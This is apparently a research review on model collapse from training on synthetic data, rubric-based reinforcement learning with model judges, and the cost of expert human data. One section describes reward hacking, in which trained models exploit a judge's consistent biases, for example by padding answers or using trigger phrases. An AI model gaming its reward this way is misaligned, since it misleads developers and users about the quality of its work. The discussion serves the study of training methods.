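More synthetic data made perplexity worse. He et al. trained every model for ten passes through its data, so a model given five times as many reports also got five times as much training on the same few phrases. This probably made it assign even lower probability to anything else.

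The filter used a larger language model to turn each report into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. He and colleagues kept the 75% of synthetic reports closest to real ones and preferred the unusual half of the real reports. Vocabulary more than doubled but was still only 93 words, and perplexity hardly changed. Since they selected both the synthetic and the real reports, it isn't clear which selection helped.

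An embedding is also a weak substitute for a reader. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared embeddings with people's judgements of how similar two answers were in meaning. The correlation was 0.42 for whole answers and 0.61 when they matched the answers sentence by sentence. The study used a newer embedding model and ordinary chatbot answers, so the figures may not hold for X-ray reports. But a single changed word can reverse a diagnosis, and it may barely change the similarity score for the whole text.

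### No experiment with human verification

He and colleagues write that the drift occurs "in the absence of mandatory human verification", and they recommend that clinicians sign off on generated text. None of their experiments tested whether human verification prevents the drift. The physicians edited summaries only to measure how bad the summaries were, and no model trained on the corrected versions. The remedies took outside information from existing human records or from distances to those records.

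They also argue that human review would fail in practice because a hurried clinician would miss errors in fluent text. That may well be true, but their two physicians were told to edit carefully and rewrote most of the late summaries. To test the argument, someone would have to give reviewers a realistic workload and count the errors they miss.

A direct test of human verification would train one chain of models on drafts that physicians had corrected and another on the same drafts uncorrected. In theory, the corrected chain should settle at the physicians' standard, including any bias they share. But this generator is so weak that correcting its drafts is close to writing from scratch, so the corrected chain would mostly learn from human text. The test would be more informative with a model whose drafts needed only a few changes.

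The experiments support keeping human-written records. In every generation, the real reports came from the same fixed collection, which radiologists had written in the course of their work. A developer with such a collection has to preserve it and know which records people wrote, but doesn't have to buy new labels for each generation. This works as long as the old records still describe current medicine. A hospital that adopts a new drug will need records about it, and if a model drafts them, their value as human-written data depends on how carefully clinicians correct the drafts.

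### How much the writing settings contributed

Some of the drift may have come from the settings used to generate the text rather than from retraining itself. He and colleagues generated the X-ray reports in the table above with common settings that favour likely words. A temperature of 0.7 makes likely words even likelier, and a top-p of 0.95 excludes the least likely words once the others add up to 95% of the probability.

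In a simplified case, a report either mentions a finding or denies it, and the model has correctly learned that 20% of reports mention it. With these settings, the finding appears in about 12% of the first synthetic dataset. If the next model learns that frequency exactly, the finding appears in about 6% of the second dataset. In the third, it falls below the cut-off and disappears. This loss does not depend on chance, so it would happen even with a billion reports.

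The model that described real X-rays used beam search, which looks for the single most probable text. A finding to which such a model assigned a 40% probability could be missing from every report. He and colleagues kept these settings fixed, so the experiments can't separate their effect from that of retraining. Developers do use similar settings, so the danger is realistic, but they might reduce the drift with little effort by using different settings to generate training data than to generate the text clinicians see.

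### Figures that disagree

Several of the study's numbers conflict. The composite safety score for X-ray reports falls from 0.843 to 0.381, a drop of 55%, but the text elsewhere gives the drop as 70%. Detection of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) falls to almost nothing in one analysis but stays stable in another.

The results for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, conflict. In the safety analysis, detection falls from 82% to 30%. In another analysis, the share of reports that identify a pneumothorax rises from 34.2% to 95.2%, even though 95.2% of reports also call the image normal. The second analysis may have counted the phrase "no pneumothorax" as a detection. The safety analysis checked for negation, so its figures are probably more reliable.

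Text became less useful across several datasets and models, so the general direction doesn't depend on any of these numbers. The exact rates are less reliable, including the much-quoted rise in false reassurance, which comes from the same set of X-ray reports.

### Whether the conditions are realistic

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that warnings about model collapse rest on confused definitions and unlikely conditions. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In some, collapse means that the average error rises slightly, drastically or without limit. In others, it means that variety disappears, rare cases vanish, or the model invents things no real source contains.

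Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse because they define the word differently. In one experiment, the error of a face-image generator doubled over five generations and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran the experiment had defined collapse as any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who use the word only for error that grows without limit, took the same graph as evidence that the model had not collapsed.

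The medical results meet several definitions of collapse, but not the same ones each time. The X-ray reports lost variety and rare findings, while the glaucoma records gained irrelevant words. Knowing which of these happened is more useful than deciding whether to call it collapse, because a hospital would check for them in different ways.

Like Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that many of the experiments replace all the data in every generation. They think a realistic study should let synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, while the quantity and quality of training data and the computing power all increase. In their main experiments, He and colleagues replace all the data each generation and use small models and datasets of constant size. They acknowledge that contamination in practice may be more gradual.

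This objection is weaker for hospitals than for developers of general models, the case Schaeffer and colleagues had in mind. Although hospitals keep old notes, a developer who wants a model to know current drugs and procedures may train it mainly on recent ones. If models drafted nearly all of those, synthetic notes will have nearly replaced human-written ones in the training data. The experiment is therefore more realistic when clinicians write less themselves and the training data don't go back far.

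*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that earlier work found larger models and datasets can make collapse worse, so the small size of the models doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem. A stronger model would presumably start from better summaries, but that doesn't show how quickly they would deteriorate.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ask how long collapse would take. In a simple model, each generation copies the frequencies it finds in a sample of $D$ items. The expected number of generations until only one kind of item remains is proportional to

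$$D \cdot H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the original data, a measure of their variety. For a dataset as large and varied as the public internet, that would be trillions of generations.

Rare cases can disappear far sooner. A disease expected once in a sample has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single generation, almost regardless of the sample's size. Settings that make the model favour likely words increase this risk.

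*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* raises a further objection to the several definitions that judge collapse by expected error. Expected error is an average over many hypothetical chains of training, but a developer can run only one. The paper therefore defines collapse by the probability that a single chain ends up at least some fixed distance from the truth. The model has collapsed if that probability approaches 1, regardless of the expected error.

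The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect average error to grow disastrously when real and synthetic data accumulate together. They do expect models to lose some rare data, but they say it is unclear how much and how fast. In medicine, losing rare findings could do serious harm even if average error hardly changed.

### Posts and political opinions

The experiment in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* by Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) comes closer to the conditions that Schaeffer and colleagues ask for. It used tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, let the data accumulate over 20 generations and added new human-written text each time. In each generation, one of four small models was fine-tuned on a sample of everything collected so far.

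With one collection of tweets, there was almost no drift when one new post in 16 was synthetic. Quality and variety fell more when the share was an eighth or a quarter. Beyond a half, a further increase made little difference. Fresh human data therefore helped a great deal, but the posts still deteriorated when a quarter of the additions were synthetic. (A model judge scored the quality, so any bias it had would affect these results.)

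The same share of synthetic data did more harm to some collections than to others. To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the five collections into 800 groups of similar texts and ran two chains on each group. Groups with more varied wording tended to deteriorate more, while groups with higher quality tended to deteriorate less. Groups that covered a wider range of topics also tended to lose less quality. These are correlations, and they varied between collections, but they are a reason not to assume that a percentage of synthetic data that is safe for tweets is also safe for discharge summaries.

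Kovač and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of sources. A model's output for each source depended mostly on the human data from that source. If this holds more widely, even plenty of human-written news would do little to keep a model's medical notes from degrading, and each professional field would need its own human-written data.

The original political bias grew, shrank or reversed, depending on the leaning of the human posts. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) cites a study by Wang and others (2025) in which repeated training amplified political bias. Amplification is evidently possible but not universal, so developers can't assume the direction of the error in advance and correct for it.

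Most of these experiments retrain a model on its own output or on a pool of text that one chain of models produced. In practice, several companies' models write text that all of them may later train on. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) studies such a shared pool and varies how much of it one supplier writes. As the title indicates, a dominant supplier slows the drift more than it changes its direction.

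Comparable experiments on legal documents and fiction would be valuable but appear to be missing. A legal model could lose unusual but valid arguments, as the X-ray model lost fractures. In fiction there is no correct frequency to preserve, so researchers would have to decide how much variety readers want.

### Models already in use

No published study appears to have measured drift in a deployed system and shown that synthetic data caused it. For medical records, Shih calls the danger a "theoretical vulnerability". The closest evidence comes from comparisons of released models, which show whether their answers are becoming more uniform but not why.

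In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 language models, eight times each. Asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. Researchers had asked American students to list trees about twenty years earlier, and only 31% put oak first. The models' answers were more uniform than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare.

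To look for a trend, Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given everyone else's. If the other models give an answer with probability $q$, its score is

$$-\log_2 q,$$

so an answer that half of them give scores 1 and one that an eighth of them give scores 3. Across six major families of models, later releases scored somewhat lower, which means they were more conventional. But later releases also included more small, fast models. Once Parikh separated these from the large ones, the overall trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. Four families did become more conventional, while in Anthropic's Claude family some of the newest models moved the other way.

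Qiu and colleagues studied longer answers from five families of models released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of features such as wording, grammar and layout. A model's answers to the same question became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. When they compared different models, 21 measures changed significantly, and the answers moved further apart on 14 of them.

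Even the claim that models give similar answers is in dispute. An influential 2025 study reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the metaphors fell into just two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the analysis with three other clustering methods and found many clusters. Parikh's one-word answers avoid this problem because two words either match or don't, but they are weak evidence of how much whole essays or clinical notes vary.

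Uniform answers could also have causes other than synthetic data. Parikh examined models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The largest shift towards the common answers came with fine-tuning on example answers, but in more than half the categories, the model ranked the most common answer first before any fine-tuning.

One pattern may come from synthetic data. When asked to pick any word, the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The open model OLMo never chose it before fine-tuning but chose it 14% of the time afterwards. Its fine-tuning data included model-written output from an imaginary random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the tool returned the word only 21 times, the word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and Parikh presents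 the link as a correlation.

Two DeepSeek models show that the effect of synthetic data depends heavily on the rest of the training. One, trained partly on the output of another DeepSeek model, gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. A later model also had synthetic data in its lineage, but it gave the same answer every time in only 7 categories and was among the least conventional of all the models.

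To isolate the effect of synthetic data, researchers would need successive versions of a deployed model that differed mainly in how much synthetic data they were trained on, and a record of those amounts. Developers rarely publish such records. A hospital that had marked which notes a model drafted might be able to run a smaller study. It would check whether rare findings became less frequent in those notes than in notes clinicians wrote for similar patients.

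## Experiments that train with model judges and expert rubrics

The medical models in the retraining experiments drifted when trained on text that nobody had judged. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, every answer gets a score before the model learns from it. Where no automatic checker exists, some developers have experts write a rubric for each prompt and use a model judge to grade the answers against it.

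### How a rubric becomes a reward

The experts give each criterion a weight, which is positive for something a good answer should include and negative for something it should avoid. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the criterion. It returns $V_j=1$ if the answer meets criterion $j$ and $V_j=0$ if it doesn't. With weights $w_j$, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jV_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0}w_j}.$$

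An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1, and a harmful answer can score below zero.

Suppose someone asks a model whether their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can use ibuprofen for a headache. The model advises against ibuprofen because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. It says paracetamol is usually safer, and adds that he could skip his warfarin for a few days while taking the paracetamol.

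| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says which symptoms need urgent care | 3 | No | 0 |
| Suggests stopping warfarin without asking a doctor | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The answer gets 9 of a possible 18 points, so its reward is 0.5. A judge that overlooked the advice to skip warfarin would give it 15 points, for a reward of 0.83.

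Even a perfect judge can reward the wrong answer if the weights are badly chosen. A short answer that only advised against ibuprofen would get 10 points. If the dangerous answer also listed the warning symptoms, it would get 12, and training would favour it over the short, safe one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by marking some criteria as essential. An answer that fails one of them gets no reward, however many other criteria it meets.

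The experiments described here mostly use a training method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and each reward counts only in comparison with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If a judge scores every answer 0.1 too high, the mean also rises by 0.1, so each $A_i$ stays the same. Errors affect training when they change the scores of some answers to a prompt more than others, as when a judge overlooks a dangerous sentence that appears in only three of the eight answers.

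### From grading answers to writing rubrics

Two benchmarks supply many of the expert rubrics used in this research. For OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025), 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. For PRBench (Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote about 19,000 criteria for 1,100 tasks in their fields. Most criteria apply to only one conversation or task, so they can't be used to grade others.

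Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, used 3,600 of the HealthBench conversations for training. A full run produced about 96,000 answers. A model judge graded each answer on between 11 and 12 criteria, giving about 1.1 million verdicts in total. Each physician-written rubric was used to grade about 27 answers.

The same rubrics can be used for many training runs, whereas physicians grading answers themselves would have to start again with every new run. If, for illustration, grading an answer took five minutes and writing a rubric took an hour, physicians would spend 8,000 hours grading a single run, or 3,600 hours writing all 3,600 rubrics. Plesner and colleagues used the rubrics to train models of three sizes with up to 12 different judges, without further work from the physicians.

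Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already tested the basic method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For their medical training questions, models wrote the rubrics using reference answers. They used physicians' rubrics only in the final test, HealthBench, where the trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall rating. Breaking the judgement into criteria therefore seems to help even when a model writes the criteria.

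### Cheap judges compared with expensive ones

Plesner and colleagues asked how good the judge has to be once the rubrics exist. They had 52 language models grade the same answers and compared the verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a much more expensive model. Agreement ranged from 51% to 95.5%. They then used 12 of the models as judges to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

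Three expensive reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the trained models' answers to prompts held back from training. The table shows some of the HealthBench scores on a mixture of hard and ordinary conversations. A dash means no run was completed.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judges | 8B model | 4B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
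| None (before training) | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.46 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 84% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

For the 8B model, the judge with the highest agreement did not give the best result. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, did almost as well as Grok 4.20, which cost about ten times as much in the screening.

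The reference judges were far more expensive still. Grading 1,000 answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B. At those prices, grading the 96,000 answers of one run would cost about $12,800, $43 and $8 respectively.

Plesner and colleagues averaged the results for the 8B model over medicine, law and finance. Using Gemma 4 26B as the judge cut the estimated cost of grading by 98.8% compared with the reference judges. The model trained with it scored 1 point lower, on a 100-point scale, than the model trained with the best judge in each setting. They also tried picking the cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement, which was usually GPT oss 20B. This cut the estimated cost by 99.7% and lowered the score by 2.7 points.

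Some losses were larger than the averages show. On the mixed HealthBench conversations, the cheapest-judge rule lost 6.2 points and achieved less than half of the available improvement. The averages also exclude the two smaller models, and GPT oss 20B made both worse than they were before training.

Gemma 4 26B's one-point gap probably makes it look like a better judge than it is, because Plesner and colleagues chose it after seeing how well the trained models did. A developer would have to choose a judge before training. The researchers also did not repeat runs under controlled conditions, so some gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

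Agreement did help to identify the worst judge. LFM2 24B agreed with the reference judges about as often as expected by chance, and the smallest model trained with it ended up writing answers about one token long. But the 8B model trained with the same judge finished slightly above its starting score. On PRBench's finance tasks, training with this judge produced almost half as much improvement as training with the best one. Some of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on accurate verdicts, and may come from changes that nearly any judge rewards, such as longer answers.

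The failure of Qwen3 8B as a judge is harder to explain, and Plesner and colleagues did not find the reason. The model's score fell from 0.33 to 0.11 when it judged its own training, although its verdicts agreed with the reference judges about as often as Gemma 4 26B's did. Self-judging can't be the whole cause, since models of the other two sizes also collapsed under the same judge. A developer who screened judges only by their agreement with the reference judges could easily have chosen this one.

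### What the savings leave out

The saving of about 99% comes from using cheap models instead of expensive ones. It doesn't measure how much human work a developer can avoid, because physicians, lawyers and financial professionals had already written every rubric. Plesner and colleagues also didn't train a model with any of the reference judges, because it would have cost too much. An expensive judge might have produced a better model than any of the 12 did.

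The scores depend on the reference judges. Two experts in rubric data checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The three reference judges were unanimous on 81.5% of 454 criteria. If each criterion has a right answer, at least one judge was wrong on each of the remaining 18.5%, so the judges' average error rate was at least 6%.

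A bias that cheap and expensive judges share would do more harm than scattered errors. For example, if all the judges give confident-sounding answers too much credit, the trained model will sound more confident and its score will rise, whether or not a physician would think its answers are better.

The training and test rubrics also came from the same benchmarks, so a model can learn what HealthBench's physicians tend to ask for. The models that Ashok and May trained probably learned each dataset's conventions in a similar way. A hospital with different priorities might see a smaller gain.

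All four researchers work for Handshake AI, a company that sells expert-made data. The company has a commercial interest in the result, because cheap judges make expert rubrics more useful. That isn't a reason to reject the measurements, but researchers without that interest should repeat them, preferably with physicians grading the final answers.

### Judges without a human reference

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found that model judges agreed with human graders less often on questions the judges could not answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges a correct reference answer written by a person reduced the problem. A weaker judge with a human-written reference agreed with human graders more often than a stronger judge with a model-written one.

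The contents of a rubric can reconcile the two results. The warfarin rubric states that ibuprofen is the wrong choice and why, so the judge only has to identify that advice in the text and needs no knowledge of drug interactions. The cheap judges in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues always had this kind of help, which judges without a human reference lack. Cheap grading may work because experts have already made the difficult judgements, in which case a developer who dropped the experts would lose much of the benefit.

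A rubric helps the judge only with what the experts wrote down. If an answer recommends a painkiller that is itself dangerous with warfarin, and the rubric asks only for "a safer painkiller", the judge still needs medical knowledge to notice the mistake. The experts could remove that need with a more specific criterion, but only if they anticipated the mistake.

### When a model learns to exploit its judge

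Measuring a judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't fully test it, because training changes the answers. Suppose a judge accepts the criterion "says which symptoms need urgent care" whenever an answer contains the words "seek medical attention", even if it names no symptoms. If 4% of the untrained model's answers use the phrase without naming symptoms, and the judge is otherwise correct, it is right 96% of the time. But training makes such answers more common because they get extra reward. Once they make up 90% of the answers, the judge is wrong 90% of the time, and the average reward is higher than before.

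Yu and colleagues also distinguish between evaluation and training. A misapplied rubric adds error to the scores when a developer only evaluates a model, but during reinforcement learning, a consistent mistake in applying the rubric gives the model an incentive to produce whatever triggers that mistake.

A model can't learn to exploit a judge's errors if they are random. In an earlier study, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the results of unit tests for code. With error rates of up to 20%, the trained model stayed within about one point of a model trained on correct results. This is some reassurance that training can tolerate a judge's random errors, but it doesn't extend to judges with a consistent bias.

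In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Yixin Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with several judges and compared the results against one fixed reference judge. According to Plesner and colleagues, the trained models could exploit the judges' biases. Plesner and colleagues did not test directly for such exploitation in their own models.

One warning sign in their PRBench results is that average answers grew with every judge, from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, between 35% and 96% of the answers were cut off at the limit. Some of the extra text may have been useful legal or financial detail. But an answer that includes more material has more chances to meet a positive criterion, and it loses nothing for padding if the rubric doesn't deduct points for it.

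To fix that problem, the experts would have to add a criterion that penalises irrelevant detail, or the developer would have to limit the length of answers. A better judge would not help, because it would apply the same rubric. Someone would first have to notice the problem by reading the trained model's answers as well as its scores.

Yu and colleagues try to rely less on the model judge. For each criterion that code can check, such as a date or a number, a model extracts the relevant value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. A model judge handles only the remaining criteria. In their audits, these precautions reduced the number of bad answers that passed.

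On questions about images, the method scored higher than training that checked only the final answer. With three sets of training data, the average over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The gains are modest, and most of these questions have a known answer.

### A rubric from 100 graded examples

HealthBench needed a rubric for every conversation. Bansal and colleagues, at Vanguard, needed only one for their entire task of rewriting search queries. It has four criteria, drawn from the experts' explanations of about 100 grades, and a judge scores each from 0 to 2:

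- The rewritten query keeps the meaning of the question (35% of the weight).
- It keeps the important names, numbers and dates (25%).
- It adds terms that narrow the search (25%).
- It is a clean, single-line query (15%).

A single rubric works here because good rewrites have much in common, whatever the question is about. Good medical advice varies more from patient to patient. A criterion such as "Gives accurate information" applies to every answer, but grading against it depends entirely on the judge's own medical knowledge.

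Bansal and colleagues combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. They then trained a 1.7B model and tested it on about 9,000 questions. The table shows how often one of the first three passages contained the answer.

| Query | Answer in the first three passages |
|---|---|
| Original question, not rewritten | 71.9% |
| Model trained on a pass-or-fail search score | 68.0% |
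| Model trained on a graded search score | 71.9% |
| Model trained on a graded search score and the rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

The reported improvement of "up to 6%" is relative to the model trained on the pass-or-fail score, which did worse than leaving the question unchanged. The largest gain over the original question is about 2 percentage points. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to raise the training judge's scores.

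The graded score also gave the model more to learn from. When all eight rewrites of a question pass, or all eight fail, the pass-or-fail rewards are equal and every $A_i$ is zero. Under pass-or-fail scoring, only 6.5% of the groups had rewards that differed, compared with about 44% with the graded search score and the rubric. A rubric can therefore be useful even where an automatic checker exists, because it ranks answers that narrowly fail.

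The experts' contribution is less clear. Their four criteria are sensible, but an engineer or a language model might have written similar ones without any graded examples, and Bansal and colleagues did not test such a rubric. They also tested the method on a public set of general search questions with known answers, although the work was motivated by finance. The automatic part of the reward used those answers, so the experiment doesn't show what 100 expert grades can do in a domain with no answer key.

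Their own advice is to check the rubric again whenever the field, the document collection or the panel of experts changes.

### Reference answers in place of rubrics

A judge can compare answers with one good reference answer instead of using a list of criteria. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 judges on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers. The judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% of the time with one written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and the weakest judges improved most.

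The judges' instructions mattered too. With the same references but less guidance on how to use them, the judges reached only 74.0% or 74.8%, depending on the prompt.

Shi and colleagues then used references in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 prompts for about $40 in total, and they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on those answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote five new answers to each prompt, compared them in pairs as its own judge, and trained on the best and worst. The table shows the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model judge compares its answers with GPT-4's.

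| Training | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 53.9 |
| The same, then self-judging without references | 67.5 |
| The same, then self-judging with references | 73.1 |
| The same, then judging by a specially trained reward model | 73.9 |

Self-judging worked for Shi and colleagues but not for Plesner and colleagues, although the models were about the same size. The methods differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why. One possible reason is that Shi and colleagues collected all the verdicts before training on them, which gave the model less opportunity to adapt to its judge's mistakes.

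Using references worked nearly as well as using a reward model, which developers typically train on human or AI feedback. But this result is partly due to distillation, since the references came from a much stronger model. References clearly helped in coding and mathematics, but for one of the two models that Shi and colleagues trained, the gain was less significant on creative tasks, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference.

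They used human-edited references only in a small evaluation. One researcher revised 23 of GPT-4o's reference answers for a dataset of 319 difficult comparisons. With the revised references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more correct verdicts. The researcher had picked comparisons that GPT-4o had got wrong, so its score had more room to rise than to fall. Three other judges also improved by just under 2 points. A few human corrections seem to help even strong judges when they target the judges' errors, but finding those errors required human verdicts on the comparisons.

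### Rubrics written by models

If models could also write the rubrics, experts would lose their largest remaining task. Yu and colleagues had several leading models propose criteria for each question, then merged the proposals into one list. The models could use known answers as well as the question. Gunjal and colleagues also gave their models a reference answer. In both cases, the information about what was correct came from outside the models writing the rubrics.

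How much of a rubric a model can write unaided probably depends on where the criteria come from. Chen and colleagues classify rubrics by their source. Some criteria follow from the request itself, such as "uses no more than 200 words", and a model can read them off the prompt. Others come from published standards, such as a statute or a financial guideline, and a model can draft those if it has the right document. A third group covers things that users expect but never state. For example, a patient who asks about ibuprofen may not mention warfarin, but an experienced physician might require the answer to include a question about other medicines.

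Models may have learned many of these unstated expectations from their training data. Those they haven't learned are hard to find, because a rubric with a missing criterion looks complete. The judge will apply the rubric as written, and the trained model will score well on it. A developer can discover the omission only by comparing the rubric with one written by an expert or by having an expert read the answers.

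Existing experiments don't isolate the effect of having experts write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues mainly compared a rubric with an overall rating. Plesner and colleagues used only expert rubrics, while Yu and colleagues used only model-written ones, on different tasks. A direct test would train one model on physicians' rubrics and another on model-written rubrics, with the same medical prompts and the same judge. Physicians who had not written any of the rubrics would then compare the two models' answers without knowing which model produced which. Scoring the answers with HealthBench rubrics instead would favour the first model, since those rubrics reflect the same physicians' priorities.

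Training a third model on model-written rubrics that physicians had corrected would show whether experts need to write rubrics from scratch. Correcting a rubric may be quicker than writing one, but a physician who sees a plausible list of criteria may not notice what is missing.

### Which human work remained

| Method | Human work it avoided | Human work or outside information it still used |
|---|---|---|
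| Expert rubrics and a cheap judge | Grading about 96,000 answers in each run | An expert rubric for every prompt |
| One rubric for the whole task | A separate rubric for every prompt | About 100 expert grades and the known answers |
| Model-written reference answers | Writing references and labelling preferences | A stronger model, and human verdicts to test the judges |
| Model-written rubrics | Writing rubrics | Known or reference answers to the training questions |

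All the methods in the table trained models without people repeatedly grading answers, but they still needed outside information about what a good answer is, from experts, answer keys or a stronger model. The methods differ mostly in whether a developer needs that information once per prompt, once per task, or whenever a reference answer is missing.

The experiments also rarely had professionals assess the trained models. The reported scores came from model judges and automatic measures, and the check of 50 verdicts tested a judge, not whether the answers would be useful to a patient or client. Having professionals assess the trained models would require little grading compared with training. If physicians preferred one model's answers to another's 55% of the time, a study would need about 780 blind comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Statistically correcting a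 model judge's scores could reduce that number somewhat.

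## What human verification costs and whether the cost recurs

A study in which physicians made 780 blind comparisons between two medical models, at an hour each, would cost about $35,000 to $156,000 in wages. That range is based on hourly rates at Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and check training data for AI developers. A large developer can easily afford one such study. The total cost depends on how much of this work developers need and how often they have to buy it again.

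### Pay, revenue and customers

The lower rate, $45 an hour, comes from an advertisement for copywriting work described in 科技迷M (2026), *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), an account based on interviews with more than 30 workers. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports the upper rate, $200, which Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company paid industry experts in late 2025.

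The best-documented revenue figure comes from *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, an article in The Information based on Mercor financial documents that its reporters saw in July 2026. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

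The claim that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors is less direct. It appears in a Chinese summary of The Information's report, 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which also gives Mercor's gross margin as 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The 33% margin is consistent with paying out two thirds of revenue. In June, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and two thirds of that is $3.7 million a day. This roughly fits the company's separate statement that by August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, reported in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

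Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, cautions that Mercor reports gross revenue, which includes the money it passes on to contractors. Investors should discount the figure for that reason, but it is the right measure for estimating what developers spend on human data, because it is what they paid.

If the same 30,000 people worked every week, $4 million a day would come to about $930 a week each, or 21 hours of work at $45 an hour. Many of them probably work part-time or irregularly, as the workers in the interviews did.

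More recent figures come only from Foody. On the day Mercor announced a new funding round in November 2026, he said the company had taken in $250 million in the latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year, from more than 100 customers. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports these figures and gives valuations for two competitors: about $29 billion for Scale AI when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, and an estimated $24 billion for Surge AI. Valuations reflect the profits investors expect, so they don't show how much developers spend on human data at those companies.

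### What the money buys

Spending on human data has not fallen as models have improved. Mercor's payments to contractors grew from about $1.5 million a day in late 2025 to more than $4 million by August 2026. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. Foody sells that knowledge, but the growth so far is consistent with his claim.

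The totals don't show why developers are spending the money, because three possible kinds of spending would look the same in Mercor's accounts. Some of the money could pay for evaluation that developers have to repeat for every new model. Some could pay for expansion into new fields, where a developer needs a lot of data once and much less afterwards. Some could be a legacy expense.

The interviews show what kind of work developers request. According to 科技迷M, some developers want rubrics only for tasks on which their model still fails. Workers call these tasks "stumpers" and may spend hours finding one. This demand makes sense because a model in reinforcement learning learns nothing from a prompt on which all its answers score the same. A task that was very useful for training last year's model can therefore be useless for training this year's.

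That gives developers a reason to keep buying tasks for as long as they want better models. This is a cost of improvement, so a developer satisfied with its current model could stop paying it. It would then have to pay only the anchoring cost, which is the cost of knowing whether the model's work remains good enough. To separate the two costs, someone would need to know how much a developer spends on one field, such as contract law, over several successive models, and how much of that goes to new training tasks.

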